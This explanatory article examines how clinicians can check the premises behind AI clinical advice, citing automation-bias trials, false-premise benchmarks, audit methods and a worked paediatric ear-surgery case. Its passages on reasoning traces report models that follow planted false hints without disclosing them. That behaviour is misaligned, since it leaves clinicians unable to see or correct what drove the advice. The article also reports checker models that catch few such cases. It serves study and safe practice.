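A false label can produce evidence that seems to confirm it. Suppose 70% of patients recover with the drug and 20% without it, whether or not they are labeled "highly sensitive". If a doctor gives the drug to 25 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and 15 of the 30 others, on average 18.5 of the first group (62%) and 13.5 of the second (45%) will recover, although the drug works equally well in both. To detect the error, the doctor has to compare the two groups' recovery rates only among patients who got the drug.

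Something similar could happen in a clinic that offers fewer appointments to patients whom a system labels unlikely to attend. But the experiment probably makes doctors look worse than they are. Those who took part knew nothing about the disease or the patients except the label, and they couldn't ask anyone a question. The premise was printed on the screen, so the experiment tested whether doctors would doubt it, not whether they could find it.

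### Deciding before seeing the advice

One possible defence is for clinicians to form their own judgment before seeing the AI's. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested this with 153 primary care physicians, who each diagnosed 12 skin conditions from photographs. The researchers randomly assigned them to see the AI's suggestion either from the start or only after giving their own diagnosis. When the AI was wrong, the physicians who saw its suggestion from the start did worse.

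*Nature Medicine* published the final version in August 2026. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of the study from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, adds that physicians deferred especially strongly when the suggestion came first and included a written explanation from a language model.

The study's other findings are reassuring about physicians, but they may overstate how well physicians would resist bad advice on familiar problems. When the AI gave a fluent explanation for a wrong answer, members of the public did much worse, while experienced physicians held steady. But the task was so hard that the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time without AI, so there were few correct answers for bad advice to change.

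Everett and colleagues found no such advantage for deciding first. They randomized 70 doctors to see the AI's analysis before or after giving their own. Doctors who saw it before scored 85% and those who saw it after scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. Doctors without AI scored 75%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the AI's analysis before giving their own scored 8.9 points higher than those who saw it after.

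These results are compatible if early advice helps when it is right and hurts when it is wrong. The AI in Everett and colleagues' trial scored about as well as the doctors it assisted, so seeing its advice early did little harm. If, for example, seeing the advice first adds 3 points to a doctor's accuracy when it is right and subtracts 15 when it is wrong, then deciding before seeing it is better whenever more than one recommendation in six is wrong (3 ÷ 18). When a patient's hypertension appears resistant, the premise that he takes his blood pressure pills is false far more often than one time in six.

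But deciding first helps against a false premise only if the doctor doesn't share it. A doctor who reads the same record as the AI and also assumes that the man takes his pills will reach the same conclusion and feel more confident in it. To avoid this, the doctor has to talk to the patient before deciding.

Telling the AI what one has decided also has a drawback, because it can bias the AI's answer. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the doctors who went first pasted their answers into the system. In a sample of those cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI hadn't seen them. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 configurations of language models on 61 published cases. When the models were also given the reasoning of a clinician who had missed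 the diagnosis, they included the correct one 5.4 percentage points less often on average. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o and close to zero for Gemini 3 Pro. A doctor who wants an independent second opinion should therefore keep the first one private until the AI has answered.

### Explanations, citations and warning lights

There is only poor evidence that explanations help doctors see where an AI's reasoning goes wrong. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and images showing what the AI had relied on did not remove the effect. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (2026), Teng, Tan and colleagues randomized 111 novice medical students. Misleading explanations made the students' diagnoses significantly worse, and correct explanations did not make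 them significantly better.

Citations can mislead too. Chanda and colleagues asked their physicians to judge whether each source supported the AI's answer, regardless of what they thought of the answer. Among physicians who had been right when the AI was wrong, 23 of the 25 who thought no source supported the AI kept their own answer, compared with 8 of the 23 who thought at least one did.

The numbers are small, and nobody randomized the citations, so physicians who were already wavering may have read the sources more generously. Still, the finding matters for premises because a citation can be accurate but irrelevant to the patient. For example, a guideline that recommends six-month reviews for stable glaucoma does support the advice, but a doctor who checks only that source will become more confident without learning about the drops.

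Warnings have worked better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians trained in AI assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, half of it deliberately flawed. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks and, for each case, a rating of the advice and a red, amber or green light. The rating averaged scores from three language models of different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

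The light probably works best for errors that other models can detect from the text. If all three models read a record that omits the woman's drops, they may well show green, and her doctor would have less reason to ask about them.

### The time it takes to check

Thorough checking can use up the time that AI is supposed to save. Ashoo divides the checking into three steps. The physician confirms that the cited sources exist and contain what the AI attributes to them, then that the AI has interpreted them correctly, and finally that the conclusion follows and suits this patient. By the end, the physician has done most of the work that answering the question without AI would have taken. Even so, the national federation of US medical boards holds physicians responsible for their use of AI.

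There is little direct evidence on how long such checking takes in practice. Clinical Trials Arena reports that trained clinicians needed an average of 92 minutes to mark the errors in a single AI-written summary, but they did this for research, and no working doctor would be so thorough. In a trial of treatment decisions cited by *AI Consilium*, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took longer. The physicians who tested AI-drafted adherence reports saved no time either. Having doctors decide before they see the AI's answer adds less time. Everett and colleagues' doctors took about 11.5 minutes per case when they went first and 10.5 when the AI did, and the difference could be due to chance.

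Clinicians also check less well under time pressure. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, points out that people rely too heavily on automation when they are rushed or overloaded, which is when hospitals most want the help. It also describes automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a system poorly because it is usually right. If 2% of recommendations contain an error, a doctor has to review 50 on average to find one, and it is hard to stay alert when nearly all of them are correct.

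Checking a premise that is often false can be a much better use of a doctor's time than verifying a recommendation against its sources. Suppose verification takes ten minutes and would reveal an error in 2% of recommendations. The doctor then spends an average of 500 minutes for each error found. Asking a patient whether she uses her drops takes perhaps half a minute. If 30% of patients don't, as in the invented clinic, and they answer honestly, the doctor spends an average of 100 seconds for each false premise found. This calculation doesn't include thinking of the question, which is the hardest part.

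## Can the AI system check its own premises?

If thinking of the question is the hardest part for a busy doctor, an AI system could help by thinking of it for her. With the glaucoma patient, it could do this in three ways:

- It could notice a false premise in the doctor's question. The doctor writes that the patient is doing well on her drops, and the system points out that she last collected them in March.
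- It could ask for a missing fact, such as whether she uses the drops, when the record doesn't mention it.
- It could state the premises of its own answer, by recommending six months and adding that this assumes she uses the drops on most days.

A system may do one of these well and the others badly. Researchers have mostly tested whether models notice false premises, and mostly with patients' questions instead of clinicians'.

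### Noticing a false premise

*Cancer-Myth* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models corrected the false assumption in each of 585 questions about cancer. No model tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, did so more than 43% of the time. In the first version of the paper, from April 2025, which tested an older generation that included GPT-4o, no model corrected more than 30%. The team designed the questions to make models fail, so these figures don't show how models handle typical questions.

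GPT-5 did much better on everyday questions. *What Patients Really Ask* (Xiong, Jia and colleagues, 2026) collected 4,012 questions about common medicines from Google's "People Also Ask" feature. About 16% contained a false assumption, for example that the US has banned metformin, a standard diabetes drug. On the 359 clearest cases, GPT-5 corrected the assumption 91% of the time, GPT-4o 86% and Claude Haiku 4.5 84%. These questions are short and the false claim is usually their main point, whereas in a patient's long account of her symptoms, a false claim may be one detail among many.

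*MedRedFlag* (Sambara, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) used longer questions from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where verified clinicians answer patients. The team used GPT-5 to search 33,090 exchanges and found 1,103 in which the clinician had corrected an assumption instead of answering the question as asked. In an example modelled on these cases, a 67-year-old woman who takes insulin has a red, injured toe and asks how to remove a splinter. She needs an urgent foot examination, and instructions for removing the splinter could delay it.

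Five models answered 100 of the questions. GPT-5 graded each response on whether it corrected a false assumption and whether it still gave the requested help. Its grades matched those of two physicians 93% of the time.

| Model | Corrected a false assumption | Gave the requested help anyway | Gave it even when told the false assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88% | 73% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78% | 60% | 33% |
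| Qwen-3-32B | 72% | 80% | 49% |
| MedGemma 27B | 71% | 74% | 40% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50% | 74% | 39% |

At least 61% of GPT-5's responses must have done both (88 + 73 − 100). Physicians looked at ten responses in which GPT-5 had corrected an assumption, and in three the correction took up at most 5% of the text. The last column shows that even when the models were given a list of the patient's false assumptions, they often answered as if the assumptions were true. This suggests that failing to notice false assumptions is only part of the problem.

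The second score is strict, since a response that told the woman to go to hospital but also explained how to remove a splinter would count against the model. The comparison with clinicians is also one-sided because Sambara and colleagues picked questions that a clinician had redirected, so the data can't be used to estimate how often clinicians miss such assumptions.

### The cost of false alarms

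When Zhu and colleagues used optimized prompts to tell models to look for false assumptions, the share the models corrected rose to 80%. But the models also objected to 41% of 150 questions that physicians had confirmed were sound, and their scores on other medical tests fell by 10%.

The same thing happens outside medicine. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026), a model told to point out false assumptions in general questions contested 74% of the false assumptions, but also 57% of the sound ones. For example, it objected that Neosporin, an antibiotic ointment, is not an antibiotic. The researchers then used a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to decide which questions to challenge. This reduced the share of sound assumptions contested to 14%, but it also reduced the share of false ones contested to 42%. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're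 Talking About* (2026) describes a similar trade-off on two sets of general questions.

The share of a model's objections that are right depends on how often the premise is false. Suppose a model catches 80% of false premises and objects to 41% of sound questions. If 16% of questions contain a false premise, as in Xiong and colleagues' collection, only about 27% of its objections will be right. Among patients with apparently resistant hypertension, 37% don't take their drugs as prescribed. If 37% of questions contain a false premise, about 53% of the model's objections will be right. A prompt to check one premise that is often false should therefore waste less of a doctor's time than a general instruction to be suspicious.

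### False statements in the record

A false premise can also reach the model through the patient's record, for example when clinicians copy a mistaken diagnosis from one note to the next. Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested how well models keep a correct answer when given misleading information in *MedMisBench*. They took 10,932 multiple-choice questions and added to each a plausible but false sentence supporting a wrong option.

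The models tested were GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each at two levels of reasoning effort, and three open models (Gemma 4 26B, Qwen3.6-27B and MedGemma 27B). Mean accuracy fell from 71.1% to 38.0%, and 51.5% of the answers that had been right became wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro at high effort scored best on the original questions but was among the easier models to mislead. It changed 65.0% of its correct answers, compared with 36.1% for GPT-5.4 at medium effort.

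Models gave up a correct answer 69.5% of the time when the false sentence seemed to come from a guideline or discharge note, 65.2% when it had no source, and 18.5% when it seemed to come from the patient. Trusting a discharge note over a patient's theory about her illness is usually sensible. It would be a mistake for facts such as whether she uses her drops, which she knows better than anyone who wrote a note, but MedMisBench didn't test such facts.

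When the prompt contained a true sentence supporting the right answer and false sentences supporting all the wrong ones, mean accuracy was 70.5%, almost the same as without any additions. So the models could often choose between conflicting statements. But in a medical record, there is often nothing next to a false premise that contradicts it.

Warning three of the models that added information might be false lowered the share of overturned answers by only 10 to 14 percentage points. Web search helped one model a lot, cutting Gemini 3.1 Pro's share from 81.5% to 16.1% on a set of very hard questions. Search can correct a false statement about medicine, but it can't confirm facts about a particular patient, such as whether she takes her pills.

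The benchmark probably overstates the problem somewhat. Clinical reviewers checked a sample of 89 questions and confirmed that the original answer was still correct after the addition for only 84% of them, so some of the changed answers may have been reasonable. The newest models tested date from spring 2026, and later ones may be harder to mislead.

### Asking for a missing fact

Arslan and colleagues (2026), in *An Engineering Framework for Curiosity Driven and Humble AI in Clinical Decision Support*, tried to make models ask more questions. Their framework, BODHI, is a set of instructions that works with existing models. The Brighter Side of News' *MIT researchers look to create a more 'humble' AI* describes its two steps. First, the model estimates its uncertainty, lists the information it lacks and writes one or two clarifying questions. It then writes a reply to the clinician, which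 may give advice or recommend passing the case to a human expert, depending on the model's confidence and the complexity of the case.

The team tested BODHI on 200 difficult cases from HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health conversations with scoring criteria.

| | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Replies with an appropriate clarifying question | 7.8% → 97.3% | 0% → 73.5% |
| Overall quality score | 2.5% → 19.1% | 0% → 2.2% |

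Communication scores fell by about 12 percentage points in both models. The team considers this an acceptable tradeoff, since a reply full of questions and caveats reads less smoothly than a confident one.

The study doesn't show that decisions improved. Nobody answered the models' questions, so there was no second recommendation to compare with the first. The 97.3% mostly shows that the model followed its instructions, which require it to write questions. GPT-4o-mini went from never asking questions to asking them in almost three-quarters of its replies, yet its overall score barely changed. Maximin Lange, one of the researchers, said in *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2026) that they had tested BODHI only on written cases. The team plans to introduce it to clinicians in a Massachusetts hospital group, according to MIT News' *How to create "humble"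 AI*.

BODHI also relies on the model's estimate of its own uncertainty, which can be too low when a premise is wrong. Lange describes models that gave advice on patients unlike any in their training data with the same confidence score as for a textbook case. If a model assumes that the glaucoma patient uses her drops, its uncertainty estimate would not reflect the chance that she doesn't.

Newer models don't necessarily request missing information more often. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 2,005 decisions about cancer treatment. In 348 of them, a deciding fact was missing and the right response was to request it. For example, the choice of drug for a bowel cancer that has spread can depend on a genetic test of the tumour. The team describes two of the newest models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, as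 tuned for decisiveness. These two unsafely committed to an answer three to five times as often as the other seven, and their overall scores were no higher. In 3 to 9% of all decisions, models named the correct next step in their reasoning but then gave a different final answer.

### Do stated assumptions explain the answer?

A system that rarely asks questions could still list its assumptions below its advice, and any current language model will do so on request. But the list is also generated text, and it may not identify what actually produced the recommendation.

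*Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026) measured how often models leave out something that influenced them. Models were given 1,153 questions from MedMisBench with a false hint, either invented evidence or a bare statement that a wrong option was correct. GPT-5.4's final responses left out the invented evidence 52% of the time and the bare statement 87% of the time. Of the responses that didn't mention the bare statement, 61% had adopted the wrong answer it pointed to. A doctor reading one of that 61% would see a medical argument for the wrong answer and no sign of the hint.

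Some models also produce a reasoning trace, the working they write before the final response. In the two open models that Linzmayer and Elhadad tested, the trace left out the hint only 2 to 19% of the time. But companies that sell the leading models generally don't show customers the full trace.

Even a reasoning trace can be misleading, because it may omit something that influenced the answer. Linzmayer and Elhadad took 40 traces in which the smallest model had followed a hint without mentioning it. They gave the model the same questions without the hints, added the opening part of each original trace, and let the model finish. When that part was long enough, the model usually still reached the wrong answer. The hint had therefore shaped the reasoning, although a reader could not have known this from the text.

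Changing one fact in the input and running the system again, known as a counterfactual test, gives better evidence of what an answer depends on. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* applied this test to patients' wishes, using two cases and 12 statements of what the patient wanted. Four models rated how aggressive their own recommendations were on a scale from 1 to 5. All four acknowledged the patient's wishes every time, but their ratings moved by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points out of a possible 4. When the wishes implied more or less aggressive care, DeepSeek-R1's ratings always moved in that direction, while Gemini 3 Pro's did so 63% of the time.

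Making GPT-5.2 list the patient's values before answering didn't make its recommendations more responsive to those values. They became slightly less responsive, though the difference could be due to chance. Recommendations that shift only a little with the patient's values aren't always wrong, since one of the two patients had chest discomfort, which may need urgent tests whatever the patient thinks about side effects. The study is a pilot, with only two cases and models that graded themselves, but it shows that a model's claim to have considered the patient's wishes is poor evidence that it has.

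The reverse test adds facts that should make no difference. In *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry*, Panda, Bose and Joshi (2026) invented 50 psychiatric patients and asked four models to score each one's risk of needing hospital care. They then added up to 50 details with little or no medical relevance, such as eye colour or a liking for chocolate.

According to the abstract, these details changed the scores in all four models, but the detailed results are more mixed. As details accumulated, GPT-4o mini's scores drifted further from the original under all four wordings of the prompt. The same happened with Llama 3.3 under three wordings and Claude Sonnet 4.6 under two, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores were mostly stable. A model whose scores drift in this way is unlikely to list a detail such as "the patient likes chocolate" among its assumptions.

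A list of assumptions is still useful, because a false premise can make the advice wrong for the patient whether or not it influenced the model. If the system writes that a six-month follow-up assumes regular use of the drops, the doctor can ask about them. If the patient has stopped using them, the doctor has a good reason to see her sooner. But the advice may be unsound even if every item on the list is true, since the list may leave out the premise that matters most.

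### A second model as checker

A hospital could use a second model to check the first one's advice. Clinicians miss many planted errors, so even an imperfect checker might be useful. Linzmayer and Elhadad used GPT-4.1 mini to look for answers that a false hint had changed. When it was given an open model's reasoning trace and guidance on what to look for, it caught 78% of them and wrongly flagged 5% of the others. When it was given only the final response, which is all most hospitals would have, it caught at most 32%.

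Checkers have trouble with ordinary clinical mistakes too. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) tested 15 models on pairs of notes that differed in one sentence, which was wrong in one of the notes. It gave a model credit only for classifying both notes correctly, because otherwise a checker that flagged every note would appear to catch every error. The models could often find the relevant passage but could not judge whether it was correct.

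Omissions may be even harder for an AI system to detect, and an unstated premise is a kind of omission. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) discusses IatroBench, a test in which a physician and a language model both rated the harm caused by what AI responses left out. The model found no such harm in 73% of the responses that the physician considered harmful. In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, sending GPT-5.2's recommendations to a second-pass "ethics auditor" changed none of the study's measures.

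Adding more models helps only if they make different mistakes. If nine models were each right half the time and their errors were unrelated, all nine would fail on only about 0.2% of decisions. In Zhang and colleagues' cancer test, all nine failed on 42.1%. Some of those failures probably reflect the scoring. For 419 of the decisions, the reference answer was what the doctors had done in a published case report, and journals tend to publish unusual cases. But all nine also failed on 35.7% of the decisions based on guidelines.

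We should expect different models to share failures, because developers train them on much of the same text, including the same journals and guidelines. Some developers also train models on the output of other models. One of the open models in Linzmayer and Elhadad's study is a version of Alibaba's Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers. If most of the training text was written on the assumption that patients take their medicine, a checker from another company will probably repeat that assumption.

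The checker usually reads the same record as well. Suppose 100 recommendations rest on a false premise, and the record contains a sign of the problem in 50 of them. A checker that catches 60% of those 50 finds 30. Adding an equally accurate second checker whose errors are unrelated to the first one's raises the total to 42, but more checkers reading the same record can't raise it above 50. Lange's warning that using AI to check AI means "cross-checking hallucinations" is too pessimistic about the 50 cases with a sign in the record, but the hospital needs new information to catch the other 50. If pharmacy refill data exposed 20 of those, it would add more than the second checker's 12.

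## How is a premise check carried out?

The facts that expose a false premise often have to come from the patient, so a premise check needs a clinician who knows what to ask. No single publication seems to set out a complete procedure, but Kuo's premise verification and several other published methods supply the parts. At the bedside, the steps are:

1. Form a judgment about the patient before reading the AI's advice.
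2. Rewrite the advice as "if these things hold, do this".
3. List its premises about adherence, development, time, terms and the outcome that matters most.
4. Compare each premise with the actual patient.
5. Run a counterfactual test on the premise that matters most, by changing that one fact and asking the system again.
6. Accept, adapt or reject the advice.
7. Record why.

In an invented case, a nine-year-old boy had surgery six months ago for cholesteatoma, a destructive skin growth in the middle ear. He lives three hours from the hospital. Based on his record, an AI system recommends a review every three months and discharge at five years. The output also describes his hearing as "recovered".

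### The surgeon's own plan

Before opening the advice, the surgeon examines the boy, talks to his parents and writes a one-line plan of her own: two visits a year, a scan at one year and another hearing test. She does this first because even experts find a suggestion on the screen hard to ignore. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. Very experienced readers rated 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced readers, the figures were 80% and 20%. The researchers made 12 of the last 40 suggestions wrong on purpose, so the study doesn't show how often wrong suggestions mislead readers in practice.

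The surgeon's plan differs from the AI's on the number of visits and on the boy's hearing, so she looks for false premises there first.

### Rewriting the advice as conditions

She then turns the AI's three statements into conditions:

- If the family can make a six-hour round trip every three months, and an ear examination will reveal any returning disease, review him every three months.
- If the disease is unlikely to return after five years, discharge him then.
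- If "recovered" means that he hears well enough at school, do nothing more about his hearing.

Advice written this way is easier to check. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research showing that explanations make people less likely to over-rely on AI when verifying its output is easy compared with doing the whole task alone. It is easy to find out, for example, whether a family can travel four times a year.

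Software can also write the conditions. In *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested a system that lists what must be true before each treatment option is used and gives a fallback. One case was a 68-year-old on continuous oxygen whose lung cancer had probably returned. The system ranked cautious radiotherapy first, provided that tests confirmed the recurrence and showed that the lungs could tolerate treatment. If they didn't, it recommended gentler palliative care. If the results remained uncertain, it kept to the more cautious option and reassessed later.

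In the main experiment, 250 physicians wrote plans for nine cases each, three without help, three with reference material and three with the system. Wang and colleagues scored the plans from 0 to 100 on how fully they met requirements set by a panel of specialists. The average scores were 53 without help, 61 with reference material and 66 with the system, and the biggest gains were in naming alternative treatments and the conditions for choosing them.

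The score is a rough measure, though. When the researchers deleted relevant content from plans, the score fell in 20 of 36 tests but rose in 15. AI models did the scoring, and nobody used the plans to treat patients.

### Comparing the premises with the boy

| Premise | What the advice assumes | What the surgeon finds |
|---|---|---|
| Adherence | The family will come four times a year | They missed one of the first two reviews because his father couldn't get the day off |
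| Development | A schedule for adults suits a child | Cholesteatoma tends to grow more aggressively in children |
| Time | The disease rarely returns after five years | His disease was extensive, which makes a late return more likely |
| Terms | "Recovered" means he hears normally | His hearing threshold improved from 45 to 28 dB, but he mishears his teacher |
| Outcome valued | Finding disease early is worth any amount of travel | His parents want to find it early, but not at the cost of a school day every three months |

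Each visit takes six hours of travel, which affects how often he should be seen. A visit every three months for five years would mean 20 visits and 120 hours of travel. Two visits a year for five years, then one a year for another five, would mean 15 visits and 90 hours, and would cover ten years instead of five. A clinic near his home could do some of the hearing tests. It is uncertain whether two visits a year would find disease as early as four, but more frequent visits only help if the family can attend them.

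The discharge date depends on the extent of the disease. In the Toronto study, ears with severe disease had about an 18% chance of recurrence between years five and ten, so the surgeon leaves the date open. If the patient stays under review for ten years, he will be 19, and someone will have to transfer him to an adult clinic.

The hearing result matters now. At 28 dB the boy's hearing has recovered by one common definition but not by another. What he can hear in class is more important than the label, so the surgeon orders a test of how well he understands speech and suggests a seat near the front. She doesn't take his better hearing as a sign that the disease is gone, because cholesteatoma can itself conduct sound.

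A check using the five headings could miss another premise, that an ear examination is enough to find returning disease. In *Cholesteatoma surgery in the pediatric population*, MRI detected all of the residual disease and most of the new growths, which an ear examination alone would probably have missed. The surgeons in that study had filled the bone cavity behind the ear, which hides it from view, so the result may not apply to every operation. But if the boy had this operation, even 20 ear examinations could miss disease that an MRI would show.

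*ESR Essentials* recommends waiting at least 12 months after surgery before scanning in most cases, because a scan can miss remnants smaller than 2 to 3 mm. At the growth rates it gives, 2.7 to 4 mm a year, a tiny remnant would take about 9 to 13 months to reach 3 mm. But waiting much longer gives the disease time to spread and may mean a bigger operation. *Modeling residual cholesteatoma growth rate*, a 2026 meta-analysis, notes that there is no established guideline for the best timing.

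The centre described in *MRI-DWI detection of residual cholesteatoma* scans at one, three and five years. The same article cites studies in which MRI found from 40% to 100% of returning disease, so patients still need the other visits after a clear scan. The surgeon books the boy's first scan for the same day as his one-year review, which saves the family a journey.

### The counterfactual test

A premise is most worth testing if a system that ignored it would cause serious harm. For the boy, that premise is the extent of his disease, because a child discharged with silent disease may not see a specialist again until the disease has done damage. The surgeon enters the case twice, without the boy's name or other identifying details, changing only "extensive cholesteatoma" to "small, confined cholesteatoma".

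If the system recommends discharge at five years both times, its advice probably doesn't depend on the extent of the disease, and she has no reason to trust the five-year figure for this boy. If it recommends longer follow-up for the extensive disease, its advice changes in the right direction, but she still has to judge whether the follow-up is long enough. If it recommends shorter follow-up, she should disregard its discharge date.

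Language models can give different answers to the same question, so she should first run the unchanged case two or three times. If the answers already vary between discharge at five years and at ten, a difference after she changes one fact means little. She should also change only the fact, without hinting at the answer, because a question like "The disease was extensive, so is five years really enough?" tests whether the system agrees with her.

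A system designed to state its conditions can still fail this kind of test. Wang and colleagues changed the facts in 16 cases to make 48 variants and checked whether the system's plans changed appropriately. Thirteen met all six requirements, 12 had a clear gap, such as a missing prerequisite or fallback, and 23 needed a clinician's review. These counts are approximate because physicians who rechecked individual requirements agreed with the AI judges only about 40% of the time.

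### The three-step source check

Suppose the system cites *ESR Essentials* in support of discharge at five years. *Safeguarding Clinical Reasoning* proposes a short check for clinicians who don't have time to read the original study:

1. Confirm in a credible database that the source exists.
2. Confirm that the abstract's conclusion or a formal recommendation supports the claim.
3. Make the AI state the source's most important limits, such as which patients it covers.

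The source exists, but it doesn't support the claim, because the five years it gives is a minimum for MRI. It is also limited to imaging and describes the frequency of follow-up as debated.

Asking the AI for the limits is the weakest part of the check, because its answer may leave out the one that matters. Looking for them in the source is safer. Kuo's own figure for late recurrences would pass the first two steps, even though it is based on only seven cases.

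Even a source that passes all three steps can't show whether this boy's father can get a day off work.

### Accept, adapt or reject

The surgeon can accept advice if its premises are true, or if the false ones wouldn't change the decision. She adapts it if she can correct for a false premise, and rejects it if the main reason for following it no longer applies. If she can't find out whether an important premise is true, she can choose a plan that is reasonably safe either way and set a date to reassess.

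Sometimes making the premise true is better than changing the plan. If the hospital could pay for transport and offer Saturday appointments, the family might manage four visits a year. In this case, the surgeon adapts the schedule, rejects the discharge date and replaces the word "recovered" with the test result.

Her note could read: "AI advised three-monthly review and discharge at five years. Changed to two visits a year, with MRI at one year, because the family lives three hours away and has missed a review. No discharge date, as disease was extensive. Hearing 28 dB, mishears teacher." *How to Establish Oversight for Clinician-Facing Mental Health AI Tools*, a guide for mental health teams, recommends documenting when and how clinicians use generative AI and how it influences their decisions, which may otherwise be hard to trace. The note also puts the missing facts in the record, where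 the next clinician or AI system can find them.

### How much checking does a decision need?

The effort should depend on how much harm a wrong decision could do and how easily someone could reverse it.

| Advice about the boy | Reasonable check |
|---|---|
| Wording of a leaflet on keeping the ear dry | Read it before handing it over |
| A review every three months | Ask whether the family can come, and adjust at the next visit |
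| Discharge, or a second operation | Go through every step and ask a colleague |

The surgeon can leave the discharge date unsettled today, but she needs to keep it out of the booking system, where it could take effect in five years without anyone checking it again.

Kuo also matches the effort to the risk. He reserves the full framework for decisions that involve irreversible treatment, major resources or long-term outcomes, and suggests a lighter version for administrative and educational tasks. But most advice about a chronic disease affects long-term outcomes, so a clinic that followed this literally would have to use the full framework for a large share of its patients. Reversibility is a better guide, because a clinician can correct many long-term plans at the next visit.

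### Checking a sample of charts

A hospital can look for premises that fail repeatedly by drawing a random sample of patients for whom the system gave advice. Reviewers mark whether each important premise held, failed or remains unknown, then count the failures by patient group.

Suppose the hospital checks 60 charts to see whether patients could attend the recommended follow-up. If it finds no failures, the true failure rate could still be about 5%, because a system with that rate would produce 60 charts without a failure about one time in 20. If it finds nine failures, the best estimate is 15%, but the true rate could be roughly 8% to 26%.

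The overall rate can hide a problem in one group:

| Travel time to the hospital | Charts | Failures | Rate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under an hour | 40 | 2 | 5% | 1–17% |
| An hour or more | 20 | 7 | 35% | 18–57% |

These ranges are wide, but the hospital has good reason to change how it uses the advice for distant patients. If only five of the 60 patients had lived far away, the hospital could hardly have known whether a change was needed. It should therefore sample extra charts from small groups it is worried about and report their results separately.

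Unknown answers need their own column. If nine premises failed, 21 held and 30 could not be determined from the charts, the failure rate in the sample could be anywhere from 15% to 65%. Counting the unknowns as successes would give 15%, the lowest possible figure. Calling some of those 30 families would be more useful than reviewing another 60 incomplete charts.

*Artificial intelligence-based diagnostic decision support for primary care of older adults*, published in September 2026, shows how a hospital could organize reviews. Ten primary care clinicians each read 80 randomly assigned visits. Each visit came with a list of diagnoses and orders from one of two AI models or from the clinicians who had seen the patient. The reviewers marked the items they disagreed with and added missing ones, without knowing the source of the list. Each reviewer received $1,000, or $12.50 per visit. The reviewers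 judged only the recommendations, but a hospital could add a question about premises to the same form.

### The medical algorithmic audit

The best-developed published method for a hospital is probably the one that Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022) describe in *The medical algorithmic audit*. It has five stages:

- *Scoping:* Define what the system is for and what effect it should have on care.
- *Mapping:* Work out what happens to the patient before and after the system is used, and list what could go wrong.
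- *Artifact collection:* Gather the data, the documents and earlier evaluations.
- *Testing:* Study the errors, compare patient groups and try difficult inputs.
- *Reflection:* Decide whether to continue, restrict or stop using the system.

Their example is an AI system that detects hip fractures on X-rays and was wrong in 2.5% of cases overall. When the auditors read through the errors, they noticed many patients with abnormal bones or joints. They then labelled all such patients in the data and found an error rate of 50% among them. In effect, they had discovered the premise that the patient's hip had a normal shape before any fracture.

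Liu and colleagues compare trying difficult inputs with counterfactual reasoning. A hospital can try these inputs without the model's code if it has a way to submit new cases, which they think developers should provide.

The auditors focus on inaccurate outputs, but they also count a correct output as an error if the system clearly reached it through a flawed process. Advice to review the boy every three months might match the reference answer and pass as accurate. The auditors could still find the problem at the mapping stage if they asked what happens after the advice is given, including whether families can attend. Charts with failed premises would then be a natural starting point for the testing stage.

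Restricting the system to patients who live nearby would prevent some errors, but Liu and colleagues warn that such limits can create a two-tier service. The hospital could instead give the system each patient's travel time and repeat the audit.

Other methods focus on medical knowledge. Bragazzi's conceptual paper, *Toward Clinical Generative AI*, draws on the literature and consultation with experts to propose 11 ways to verify that AI advice is evidence-based.

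### How the check goes wrong

A busy clinician can tick "adherence" without asking the patient anything. This is harder if the form requires a fact, such as "missed one of two reviews". If clinicians at a clinic mark every premise as held on every form, someone should phone a few patients and compare their answers with the forms.

The list of premises can also grow without limit. Liu and colleagues describe the number of factors that could affect a medical AI system's performance as "near to infinite", so they rank the risks. In their hip fracture example, the auditors scored each risk from 1 to 4 for severity and for likely frequency. A clinician can use a simpler rule and leave out any premise that wouldn't change the plan if it were false.

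Long lists of premises also lead clinicians to reject sound advice. If a recommendation has 20 premises, each with an independent 95% chance of being true, there is a 36% chance that all 20 are true (0.95²⁰). A clinician who rejected every such recommendation with a false premise would reject nearly two-thirds of them, including many that were still right for the patient. Rejecting everything the AI said about the boy would also discard the sound advice to keep watching his ear.

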